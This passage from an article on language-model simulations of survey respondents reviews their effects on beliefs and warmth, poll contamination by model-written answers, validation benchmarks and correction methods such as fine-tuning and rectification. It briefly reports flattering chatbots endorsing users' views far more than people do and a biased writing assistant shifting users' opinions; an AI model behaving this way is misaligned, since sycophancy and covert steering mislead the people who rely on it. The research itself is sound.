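The chatbots exaggerated the difference between the parties. They were 1.49 points apart, compared with 0.42 for real party members. Yet people's estimates improved, because most participants had started with something worse. Suppose someone's estimate is off by *e*, the chatbot is off by *b*, and the person moves a share *w* of the way towards the chatbot. Their new error is

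(1 − *w*)*e* + *wb*.

The average Democrat initially placed Republicans 1.57 points too low, and the chatbot placed them about 0.64 points too low. Moving halfway toward the chatbot's estimate would reduce the average Democrat's error to about 1.1 points, but a Democrat whose estimate was already correct would end up about 0.3 points too low. The same caricature can therefore improve the estimates of people who know little about a group while misleading people who know it well.

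The Republicans improved even though their average estimate of Democrats was closer to the truth than the chatbot's. Their individual guesses, some too high and some too low, were off by 0.70 on average, compared with 0.43 for the chatbot's, so many of them could become more accurate by moving towards the chatbot's estimate.

The accuracy result is not enough to conclude that simulated people generally improve beliefs. It has no control group, so some of the change could come from answering the questions twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The participants also estimated only the typical member's answers. One would expect homogenised simulations to leave people convinced that Republicans all think alike, but someone who made that mistake would still score as more accurate if they had learned the right average from a chatbot.

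Feelings changed as well as beliefs, and here the researchers did use control groups. Democrats who talked to a simulated Republican rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played a video game. In another experiment, talking to a simulated opponent raised the share of people who chose to talk to a real one from 61% to 67%. Nearly half of the chatbot's messages contradicted stereotypes about the party it was playing, and only 1.5% reinforced them, so it may have been more reassuring than a random sample of real partisans would be. But the real cross-party conversations in the study were also civil, so politeness alone doesn't make the chatbots unrealistic.

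Most of the changes faded. A week after a five-minute conversation, an initial gain of nearly 10 points in warmth had shrunk to about 1 point, which could have been due to chance. That follow-up didn't measure beliefs about the other party's views. Kim and colleagues did measure them at least four weeks later, and one effect was still clear. People whose own party's chatbot had disagreed with them still saw their party as further from them. A single conversation is probably a weak test, though, because people who use chatbots talk to them repeatedly.

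People may also prefer simulated opponents to real ones. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked how many minutes people would spend thinking about their own death to avoid a three-minute talk about immigration. The average was 9.7 minutes when the partner was a human opponent and 5.1 when it was a chatbot. The medians were almost the same, at 3.4 and 3.0, so most of the difference came from a minority with a strong aversion to human opponents. These people could learn the most from real contact, and a simulation might either lead them to it or replace it.

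### Agreeable chatbots and helpful suggestions

Outside experiments, users usually ask a chatbot for advice, tell it their opinions and notice how it responds, rather than asking it to play a Republican. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports a finding that flattering chatbots endorse users' views almost 50% more than other people judging the same situation do, and that users trust these chatbots more. A user who hears agreement every day might come to believe, without any survey evidence, that most reasonable people agree with them. That is an inference, because the finding concerns trust and approval rather than beliefs about the public.

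People trust chatbots enough that simulated opinion could change what they believe others think. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents said they at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of information from language models on subjects such as elections, climate change and health. A model's account of public opinion can also reflect people's beliefs about one another rather than their own views. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that models predict what people believe others think. If those beliefs are wrong, a model that has absorbed them could repeat the mistake to a user who asks what the public wants.

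A language model's writing suggestions affect people's opinions even when they don't converse with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions expressed in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

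*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), which concerns gender stereotypes in predictive text, reviews evidence that longer suggestions may influence opinions more than short ones. It also distinguishes implicit biases, which are hard to change for long, from weaker beliefs that respond to new information. Guesses about what other people think are probably mostly of the second kind. But the writing experiments measured people's own opinions, so we can still only guess whether a writer who keeps seeing the same suggestion also concludes that everybody says it.

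*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that live discussions changed people's opinions and confidence to a similar degree whether the partner was a human or a bot. But a popular model can give millions of people the same slant, while a persuasive friend affects only a few.

### Feedback between people and models

Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that a model can amplify a slight human bias and pass it back to people. Participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad on average, and chose "sad" about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers chose "sad" about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers became more biased, to a greater extent than when the answers came from other people.

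Another of their experiments tested something closer to stereotyping. People saw pictures of financial managers made by an image generator, which mostly drew white men. They then became more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager. The generated pictures changed beliefs about real people, but beliefs about who holds a job may be easier to change than beliefs about what a group thinks.

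Simple models show how such effects could build up in a population. Suppose people's stated opinions are a mixture of their own starting view and the average of the posts they read, with weight λ on the posts. If a share φ of posts passes through an AI editor that shifts each of them by *b* points, the average opinion eventually settles

λφ*b* / (1 − λ)

points from where it began. With 40% of posts edited and a shift of 5 points each, the final change is 2 points if λ is 0.5 and 18 points if λ is 0.9. Everything depends on how much people follow what they read, which is the number nobody knows well. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) runs a more realistic model on real social networks, using an open Google model to edit posts about abortion. The editing made the posts more favourable to abortion, and average opinion in the simulation rose as more users adopted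 it. The bias in the editing is a measurement, while the change in opinion is a calculation.

### Simulated answers inside human surveys

Polls of real people should break such a loop, but some poll answers now come from models too. *Synthetic social data* (2025) cites research by Zhang, Xu and Alvero finding that around 34% of participants on an online platform where people answer surveys for pay use AI tools to help answer open-ended questions. The figure may be much lower for telephone polls or questions that take one click. Zhang, Xu and Alvero also found that model-written answers were more alike and more positive than those people wrote before ChatGPT, especially about social groups.

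The effect on a survey's results depends on how many people do this. If a third of respondents hand in model-written answers with 60% of the human spread and the same average, the spread of the whole survey falls to

√(2/3 + 1/3 × 0.6²) ≈ 89%

of its true value. Readers of that survey would see a public that disagrees a little less than it does. Deliberate manipulation could do much more. OECD's *AI-Generated Survey Responses Undermine Public Opinion Polls in the US* (2025) summarises a Dartmouth study in which model-written responses evaded detection and could change the results of major election surveys. That establishes a vulnerability and not how often anyone exploits it.

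Contaminated surveys and generated text can then become training data. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that when each generation of a model learns only from the previous generation's output, rare cases disappear first and the output eventually loses most of its variety. They called this model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers usually keep the old data. In their experiments, models did not collapse when each generation's output was added to the original human data instead of replacing it.

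The reply is convincing about collapse, but a stable loop can still lose variety. Imagine that each model's answers have 60% of the spread of the data it learned from. With no human data, 8% of the original spread is left after five generations. If half of the training data always comes from people, the variance *v* of the training data, as a share of the human variance, settles where

*v* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 × *v*,

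which gives 0.61, or 78% of the human spread. Real models needn't behave like this. The base model in Ziaei's study, for example, gave answers that varied more than people's, and developers filter what they train on. But a developer who wants to keep half of the data human has to know which half that is, and a survey answer written with a chatbot's help arrives under a real person's name.

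## How to test a simulation against real people

Testing simulated answers requires real answers to compare them with, so the tester first has to make sure that those came from people and not from chatbots. The tester then has to compare each group separately, because a simulation can match the overall result and still get the groups wrong. In the earlier example, a simulation turned 60% and 40% support for a policy in two groups into 100% and 0%. If the groups are equally large, overall support is still 50%, and the overall spread of answers is also right.

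A good test therefore has several parts, which catch different problems.

| Part of the test | What it catches |
|---|---|
| New questions | Recall of published results |
| The full spread of answers | Homogenisation |
| Separate results for subgroups | Stereotyping, and errors that cancel in the topline |
| Relations between answers | Opinions that are too tidy or wrongly connected |
| A simple baseline, such as giving everyone the most common answer | High scores that require no knowledge of individuals |
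| Test-retest agreement | Targets that no simulation could reach |

### Questions the model has not seen

A model may have learned the results of any survey published before its training ended. The safest remedy is to write new questions and put them to people and the simulation at the same time. Few researchers do this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. Only one compared a model's predictions about new material with those of human forecasters.

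In December 2025, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which made it harder for the company to favour topics that suited its case. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compared the answers of 2,000 American adults with those of matching personas played by GPT-5.2. The average error was 14.5 percentage points per answer option. The 52 questions in this comparison had about six options each, so on a typical question more than 40% of the simulated respondents would have had to change their answers to match the real totals.

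New questions are hardest to simulate when the persona has little bearing on them, so a test should include some of these. The simulation's errors averaged 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care. It was off by only 3.8 points on interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park. Pollsters had probably never asked about this, but the personas included each person's party and 2024 vote, which predict the answer well. The simulation was off by 30 points on experiences of inadequate medical care and 33 on whether employers respect online degrees.

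The 14.5-point average leaves out questions that allowed several answers, such as which animals people thought they could beat in a fight. On those questions, GPT-5.2 tended to pick one or two obvious options. It never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had selected.

Morris and Leff also found that simulated percentages rose by only 0.82 points for each one-point rise in the real ones, and concluded that the model gives results closer to an even split when it is uncertain. But scattered errors would also lower this figure, even if the simulated percentages were as extreme as the real ones.

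### The full spread of answers

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 existing datasets into a standard test of how well models predict the spread of people's answers. The datasets cover participants from more than 130 countries and include opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, risky choices and ratings of jokes. For each question, 45 models predicted what share of a group would choose each option.

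The score uses total variation distance (TVD), the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into another. Unlike the distance that Santurkar and colleagues used, it counts mistaking "very" for "somewhat" as just as bad as mistaking it for "not at all". If *P* is the real distribution, *Q* the prediction and *U* an even split across the options, the score is

*S* = 100 × (1 − TVD(*P*, *Q*) / TVD(*P*, *U*)).

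A perfect prediction scores 100 and a prediction of an even split scores 0. When people's answers are almost evenly split, the denominator is close to zero, so in practice Hu and colleagues replace it with its average over the whole dataset.

In the earlier example, people split 50/30/20 on how worried they are about crime. A simulation in which everyone is very worried scores −200 by the basic formula. If people had split 90/5/5, the same simulation would score 82. Giving everyone the most common answer therefore scores well only where people largely agree.

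| Model | SimBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.5 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 29.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, post-trained | 28.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B, base model | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, post-trained | −12.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B, post-trained | −21.4 |

Ten of the 45 models did worse than an even split. Larger models generally did better, while more reasoning before answering made little difference. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

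The averages hide large differences between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67 on OpinionQA, a set of Pew questions assembled by Santurkar and colleagues, but only 6 on risky choices and −38 on one set of moral dilemmas. It may have done better on the Pew questions partly because it remembered published results. Hu and colleagues think that asking a model for the whole distribution of answers largely avoids this problem, but Pew publishes those distributions, so a model could have memorised them too.

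Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. They sorted the questions by how divided people were, using entropy on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split). Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8, post-training lowered scores. On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76/24, so a base model may be the better simulator for many contested political questions.

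Post-training seems to have two opposing effects. The researchers estimate that it directly added 6.5 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and subtracted 1.7 points by making their predictions too concentrated. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers read probabilities straight from the base models but asked the post-trained models to write down percentages.

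### Subgroups and relations between answers

SimBench includes 6,343 test cases about particular groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. All five models that Hu and colleagues examined scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower on these cases than on the general population. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men and women. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ most, so the drops would probably be smaller on a typical survey.

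Another way to look for stereotyping is to change one fact in a persona and measure how far the answers move. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) did this with profiles from a 2020 survey of Lithuanian employees. Changing whether a simulated employee was a manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. The models did not exaggerate these group differences in this survey.

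They did much worse on the relations between answers. The 263 employees had answered 68 questions about their attitudes to change, engagement with work and performance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran a psychometric audit, which tests whether answers can serve as measurements of such traits. For example, answers to different questions about engagement should correlate, and engagement should relate to performance as theory predicts.

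The 37 models mostly got the direction of these relationships right. But they did worse on indirect relationships, in which one trait affects another through a third. Seven of these were absent among real employees, and four of the seven appeared in the simulations. The researchers also trained a statistical formula on simulated employees and used it to predict real people's answers. It did worse than predicting the average for everyone, while a formula trained on real employees explained 28% of the variation. A company that used the simulation to decide how to improve performance could easily spend money on something that has no effect.

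### Baselines and ceilings

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined their measures of spread, correlation, reliability, indirect effects and group differences into a similarity score from 0 to 1. They compared each simulation of 100 employees with the full sample of 263.

| Source of the 100 sets of answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The same 100 employees' real answers | 0.89 |
| Statistical model fitted to other employees | 0.82 |
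| Best language model | 0.81 |

The statistical model, a Gaussian copula, estimates how often people give each answer and how strongly pairs of answers go together, then generates artificial respondents with the same patterns. It has an advantage over the language models because it learns from real answers to the same questions, given by employees who were also part of the full sample. But it uses no background knowledge of work or Lithuania, so matching it is a modest achievement for a language model.

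*Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested 47 models that write their answers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The newest release scored clearly lower than an earlier one in five of ten product lines, and clearly higher in none. This is surprising because in SimBench, scores closely tracked performance on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, although that comparison included only eight models.

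The profiles may explain this, because a more capable language model can't extract information that a profile doesn't contain. Each profile contained eleven facts, such as age, job tenure and organisation size. A conventional statistical model that used these facts predicted individual answers only 1.0% better than the overall answer frequencies did.

The follow-up also shows why a test needs a human ceiling, a score for real people to compare with the simulations' scores. The researchers scored a second sample of 100 real employees in the same way as the simulations, and it did worse than the best models. With 100 respondents, chance differences between samples are too large for the score to rank good simulations against real people, so this result doesn't mean that the models are more human than people.

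The usual ceiling for predictions about individuals is test-retest agreement, or how consistently people repeat their own answers. Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by this ceiling, which can make the simulation sound better than it is. Hullman and colleagues cite the earlier version of Park's study, whose simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. In the newer version, a baseline that gives everyone the most common answer already reaches 75% of the ceiling. It is more informative to report how much of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling a simulation covers.

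### Checks that need little human data

All of this requires a survey, which many users of simulations want to avoid paying for. Two cheaper checks can rule out some bad simulations first. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) tried them on a fact-checking task in which simulated men and women rated, on a six-point scale, how much harm a claim could do to particular groups.

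One check, which needs no human answers, is whether the simulation contradicts itself. If simulated men rate a claim 2 on average and simulated women rate it 4, the average for a mixed population must lie between 2 and 4. If the model gives 5 for the average person, its answers are inconsistent. A stricter version checks whether the same proportion of men and women can explain the averages for every claim on a topic.

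Neumann and colleagues tested six models on four divisive topics, with four ways of asking for the average view. Only 12 of the 96 combinations passed the basic check when it required consistency on 80% of claims, and 19 passed the stricter version, which used a different statistical test. Some failures may be less serious than they sound, because when simulated men and women give nearly identical ratings, even a small deviation puts the average outside their range.

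The other check compares the simulation with what experts confidently expect. For example, men and women should give similar harm ratings to the claim that a circle is round, but different ratings to claims about abortion. The table shows how much higher women's average ratings were than men's. The human figures are approximated from the differences that Neumann and colleagues report.

| Women's rating minus men's | Obvious or harmless claims | Abortion |
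|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | −0.1 |

None of the nine models tested this way met both expectations. A gap of 0.1 on a harmless claim would rarely matter, but losing nearly all the disagreement about abortion would. The oldest models exaggerated gender differences and most later ones erased them, so a correction designed for one model could make another worse.

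Training GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims made it meet every expectation but contradict itself more often, which is a good reason to run both checks. The check against expectations depends on the tester's judgement, since an expert who expects a stereotype will approve a simulation that reproduces it. Passing the checks proves little in any case, because a simulation that gave everyone the same answer to every question would be perfectly consistent. Neumann and colleagues intend the checks for deciding whether a larger test is worth paying for.

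### Resembling past results and trusting new ones

In most tests of simulations, a researcher shows that the simulation reproduces some known human results, then relies on it for questions that nobody has asked real people. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. They argue that even a close match to known results gives no statistical guarantee that the next result will match.

Simulated answers can simply replace human ones if two conditions, based on work by Ludwig and colleagues, are met. The model must not have been trained on the kind of material in the study, because its accuracy on familiar material would overstate its accuracy elsewhere. Its errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher is analysing.

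An invented example shows why small errors can break the second condition. Real Democrats give $6 to a charity on average and real Republicans give $4. A simulation is $1 too high for Democrats and $1 too low for Republicans. If the groups are equally large, the overall average is correct, but the gap between the parties has doubled from $2 to $4. In general,

error in the gap = average error in one group − average error in the other.

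Even a highly accurate model can bias a statistical analysis that uses its labels. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy. Using those labels biased the result by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

A researcher can avoid the first problem by using a model whose training data is public or by studying something that happened after training ended. The second is much harder to rule out, because checking the errors requires human answers to the question being studied, and a researcher who already has enough of those doesn't need the simulation.

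A test also needs to include treatments that don't work on people, because checking only effects that people are known to show can make a simulation look more accurate than it is. Hullman and colleagues describe a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 experiments in psychology and management. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but, depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people.

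Researchers can use statistics to justify trusting a simulation within a limited set of situations. Manning and Horton did this with economic games. In their approach, a researcher lists every variation of interest, such as different numbers of players and amounts of money, and collects human answers for a random sample of them. The researcher uses some of these answers to choose the best prompt and the rest to estimate its accuracy across the whole list, with a margin of error. The estimate is valid even if the model has memorised some of the games, but it doesn't apply to games outside the list. Rectification, which uses some human answers to correct the simulated ones, also provides a statistical guarantee.

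### How the test depends on the use

A simulated trial run of a questionnaire needs the least validation, because real people will answer the final version. It only has to find faults, such as a missing answer option, and a researcher could check whether it does by planting known faults in a draft. It is less suitable for choosing between two wordings. *Probable but Not Valid* cites research by Tjuatja and colleagues in which language models didn't show human-like biases when answering surveys and reacted to changes in wording that made no difference to people. Simulated people who know too much may also understand a question that would confuse real people.

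Ranking experimental effects is a more demanding test, and the evidence on it is unusually good. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and real results was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. It remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain it.

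In an article on the version published in *Nature*, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every effect doesn't change a correlation or a ranking, so this matters little to a charity choosing which three of twenty messages to test on real people, but it could badly mislead one deciding whether a message is worth its cost. Bickley also reports that combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

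The 0.85 correlation is not a reliable guide to accuracy when comparing similar messages, because effects from 70 different experiments vary widely, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Correlations were lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

Predictions about behaviour outside surveys are also useful, but their accuracy varies by subject. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted the outcomes of 78% of 276 field experiments, which study people in real-life settings. Predictions were less reliable for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. A useful comparison for the 78% would be the accuracy of always predicting that a treatment works.

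Estimating a minority's opinion is the most demanding of these uses, because the percentage itself has to be right for a group that the simulation may stereotype and that ordinary surveys barely cover. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a poll of 1,000 people contains about 50 of its members. On an evenly split question, the margin of error for those 50 is about 14 points, so the poll can't show whether a simulation is off by 2 points or 10. SimBench leaves out combinations such as older Latina women for the same reason.

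Reducing the margin of error to 5 points requires answers from about 384 members of the group. Once they have answered, the researcher knows what the group thinks about that question and no longer needs to simulate it. The test is worth the money only if the simulation is also accurate on other questions, which matching the group on the first question doesn't guarantee.

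## How to correct simulated answers with human data

The human answers that researchers collect to test a simulation can also help correct it. These answers are expensive to collect, so it makes sense to start by fixing errors that come from how researchers ask the model the question, since changing that costs almost nothing.

### Asking for percentages

A model may accurately describe how a group's answers are spread and still fail to reproduce that spread when it plays the group's members. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin. They told language models the coin's chance of landing heads, then asked for a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to heads and tails were far from those in the prompt. The models did much better when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages.

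The researchers found the same pattern with American and international survey questions and with people's interest in 235 books. When Anthropic's Opus gave percentages for a group, about 23% of the answers would have had to change to match the real ones. When it wrote answers for 30 members, the figure was 33%. Chance explains some of that gap, because even 30 draws from the real distribution would be off by about 12%. GPT-4's error was also 23% when it gave percentages, but 55% when the researchers used the probability it assigned to each option. An even split across the options had an error of 36%. Santurkar and colleagues also used the probabilities assigned to each option, so their results may understate how accurately the models could estimate public opinion.

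The percentages a model gives for a group's answers can still reflect stereotypes. Showing the model the group's real answers to five similar questions helps, and an existing survey can supply those answers at no cost. When asked how likely they were to read a book, models simulating Democrats chose "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats. Adding the five examples greatly reduced this error.

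Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how various groups had answered. The guesses were off by 25%, and GPT-4's stated percentages by 20%. The researchers don't find GPT-4's smaller error encouraging, since people are poor judges of what the other party thinks and nobody would accept a survey based on such guesses. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but researchers still ask models to state percentages. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) has each persona give a percentage for every option, then averages the results.

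### Turning words into ratings

Companies often ask people to rate how likely they are to buy a product, on a scale from 1 to 5. Models that give a number directly tend to choose 3. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, had simulated consumers reply in a sentence or two instead, and converted each reply into a distribution over the five ratings. The researchers work at Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs.

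Their software compares the reply with five reference statements, one for each rating from "very unlikely to buy the product" to "very likely". It measures the cosine similarity between the embedding of the reply and that of each statement, subtracts the lowest similarity from all five, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the similarities are 0.50, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.66. Subtracting 0.50 leaves 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.16, which become 0%, 9%, 23%, 38% and 30%. The researchers did this with six sets of statements and averaged the results.

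They tested the method on 57 surveys of ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 participants in all. The table shows results for GPT-4o.

| How GPT-4o rated the products | Match with the human spread (0–1) | Share of human reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Number, from an image of the product idea | 0.26 | 81.7% |
| Number, from a text description | 0.36 | 89.6% |
| Converted words, from an image | 0.88 | 90.2% |
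| Converted words, from a text description | 0.84 | 82.5% |

The headline result, "90% of human test–retest reliability", describes how well the simulation ranks products. It doesn't mean that the simulation predicted 90% of people's answers. The researchers calculated each product's average rating among real and simulated consumers, and the two sets of 57 averages had a correlation of about 0.72. Nobody answered the same survey twice. Instead, the researchers split each survey's real participants randomly into halves, and the correlation between the halves' averages was about 0.80. The simulation's 0.72 is 90% of that.

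Direct ratings from a text description reached almost the same figure, but their spread was very unrealistic, so the better spread is the main evidence for converting words into ratings. But a good match on spread isn't enough on its own. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash no persona, its match with the human spread rose from 0.82 to 0.91, while its share of human reliability fell from 92% to 50%. Like real people, it rated almost everything highly, but it was much worse at telling products apart.

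The conversion also creates some of the spread in ratings. Even if every simulated consumer wrote the same sentence, the software would distribute it over several ratings. A realistic overall distribution therefore doesn't show that simulated consumers differ from one another as real ones do.

Maier and colleagues tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, and acknowledge that the statements may work less well elsewhere. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) reports that the method gave the exact rating in 65% to 77% of 69 test cases from eight subject areas. The wording of the statements mattered most, and everyday language improved accuracy by 29 percentage points over formal language. When a language model graded the replies instead, the ratings had only about a quarter of the variance.

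### Personas that disagree with their party

Percentages and converted ratings improve answers to one question at a time. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* instead addresses the connections between a person's opinions, which are too strong in most simulations. It gives each persona a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values such as tradition and security, and issues on which it departs from its party. One example is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and is somewhat more conservative than like-minded people on climate change but much more liberal on regulating banks.

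The researchers assign these traits at random. Departures are most common among personas with little interest in politics and absent among those with the most interest. The researchers then lower the temperature so that each persona answers consistently, and adjust the answers to match real totals for each party.

Consistency matters because random answers can also weaken the correlations between opinions. When real people answered the same questions ten days apart, 8.1% of their answers switched sides. With the open model Qwen, 7.4% of the new personas' answers switched, compared with 15% to 18% in simulations that used higher temperatures, life stories or instructions to be diverse. The new personas' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.10 times as strongly correlated as real people's, compared with 1.66 times for ordinary demographic personas adjusted to be about as consistent as people.

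The method did less well on GPT-6.1 Sol. When the researchers adjusted the answers to match party totals, telling the model that people often hold mixed views brought the correlations closer to the human ones than the method did. Simulated people still overreacted to how news stories framed an issue. In Qwen, the effect of framing was about four to five times as large as among real people, down from more than six times with demographic personas.

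The main results also depend on each party's real totals for the same question, so somebody must already have run a poll that asked it. The method can make a population more realistic without making any digital twin more accurate. Because the departures are random, a persona based on a real Democrat may be conservative on climate change when that person isn't.

Adding true facts about each person to short personas has not reliably made simulated answers more accurate. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, gave GPT-5 each respondent's voting record and their real opinion of Trump's tariffs. The simulation was still off by 11.3 points on immigration, and it was less accurate on Trump approval than the simpler version. The setup that best predicted voting intentions for Congress was the least accurate on Trump approval. A pollster who tunes a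 simulation to match an election result may therefore make it less accurate on other questions.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

A developer can also train a model on real survey answers. Ziaei's training on pairs of answers reduced the spread, but training on a group's full distribution should preserve it. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, did this with SubPOP, a collection of 3,362 survey questions. For each question and group, training reduces

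Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the share of real people who chose an option, *q* is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all options. This penalty reaches zero only when the model's probabilities match the group's real split, and always giving the majority answer makes it infinite.

They trained models on 3,229 Pew questions, then tested them on the General Social Survey and on Pew topics left out of the training data. The table shows how far Llama 3 70B's answers were from human answers, using the same kind of distance as Santurkar and colleagues.

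| | New Pew topics | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even split across the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After training on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training also improved the simulated answers for groups missing from the training data, such as some age groups. Even so, the trained model's answers were about three times as far from the human answers as another sample of people's would be. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much training data would reduce this distance to about 0.07 on the Pew questions for a smaller model, Mistral 7B.

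Both surveys ask Americans about social and political issues, and the benefit can disappear on other subjects. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used models trained on SubPOP to estimate how many calories Americans eat in a day. The estimates were off by 181% of the true average, compared with 88% for models given only people's demographics, without this training.

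In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss directly. They built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments, and trained Llama 3 8B on parts of it.

| What was new to the model | Distance before training | Distance after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
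| Experimental conditions | 0.219 | 0.063 | 71% |
| Outcome questions | 0.224 | 0.114 | 49% |
| Entire experiments | 0.219 | 0.153 | 30% |

The 71% figure applies when a researcher has already run most of an experiment and wants to add another condition. Copying people's answers from the other conditions might also work well there, because many treatments change opinions only slightly. The 30% figure is more relevant to someone testing a new idea. On the new experiments, the untrained model did worse than predicting an even split across the answers, which uses no data and would have scored 0.203.

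As with digital twins, a more realistic spread of answers can come with worse predictions about individuals. On new experiments, training brought the answers of another model, Qwen 2.5 14B, 26% closer to the human distribution, but its accuracy for individuals fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Training on pairs of answers raised accuracy to 74.0% but brought the answers only 12% closer to the human distribution. A company would probably prefer the first version for predicting demand and the second for predicting what each customer will say.

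Few researchers have collections this large, and many have only a small pilot survey. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 74 of the 1,466 participants in a South Korean survey about true and false COVID-19 claims. They measured how well each simulation reproduced the links between people's characteristics and their ability to tell true claims from false ones, where 1 is a perfect score. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.60, while asking a model one question at a time without fine-tuning scored 0.80. Fine-tuning did best, at 0.85, when the model chose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing one, so with this little data the answer format can determine whether training helps.

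### Rectification

Rectification leaves the model alone and corrects the estimate. A researcher puts the question to a random sample of real people and simulates those same people as well. Then

corrected estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the human sample.

Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. Of 500 real people, 51% support it, compared with 61% of their simulated counterparts. The simulation overstates support by 10 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 62% + (51% − 61%) = 52%.

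The correction adjusts the 51% because the 500 people may differ from the population by chance. Simulated support is one point lower among these 500 than among all 10,000, which suggests that the sample has slightly too few of the kinds of people who support the policy.

How far to trust that clue depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. Statisticians therefore give the simulated answers a weight, λ:

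corrected estimate = real average + λ × (average of all simulated answers − simulated average in the human sample).

With λ at 1, the estimate is 52%, as before. At 0, it is 51% and the simulation has no influence.

### How many people a simulation is worth

The best weight follows from the correlation *r* between people's real and simulated answers. Measure variance in units of the human variance, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the simulated answers. The variance that remains after weighting is

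1 + λ²*s*² − 2λ*rs*,

which is smallest when λ = *r*/*s*. It then equals 1 − *r*². If simulated answers are plentiful, *n* real people therefore give as much precision as

*n* / (1 − *r*²)

people would without the simulation.

| Correlation | 500 real people are worth | Margin of error on an even split |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 500 | 4.4 points |
| 0.20 | 521 | 4.3 points |
| 0.50 | 667 | 3.8 points |
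| 0.70 | 980 | 3.1 points |

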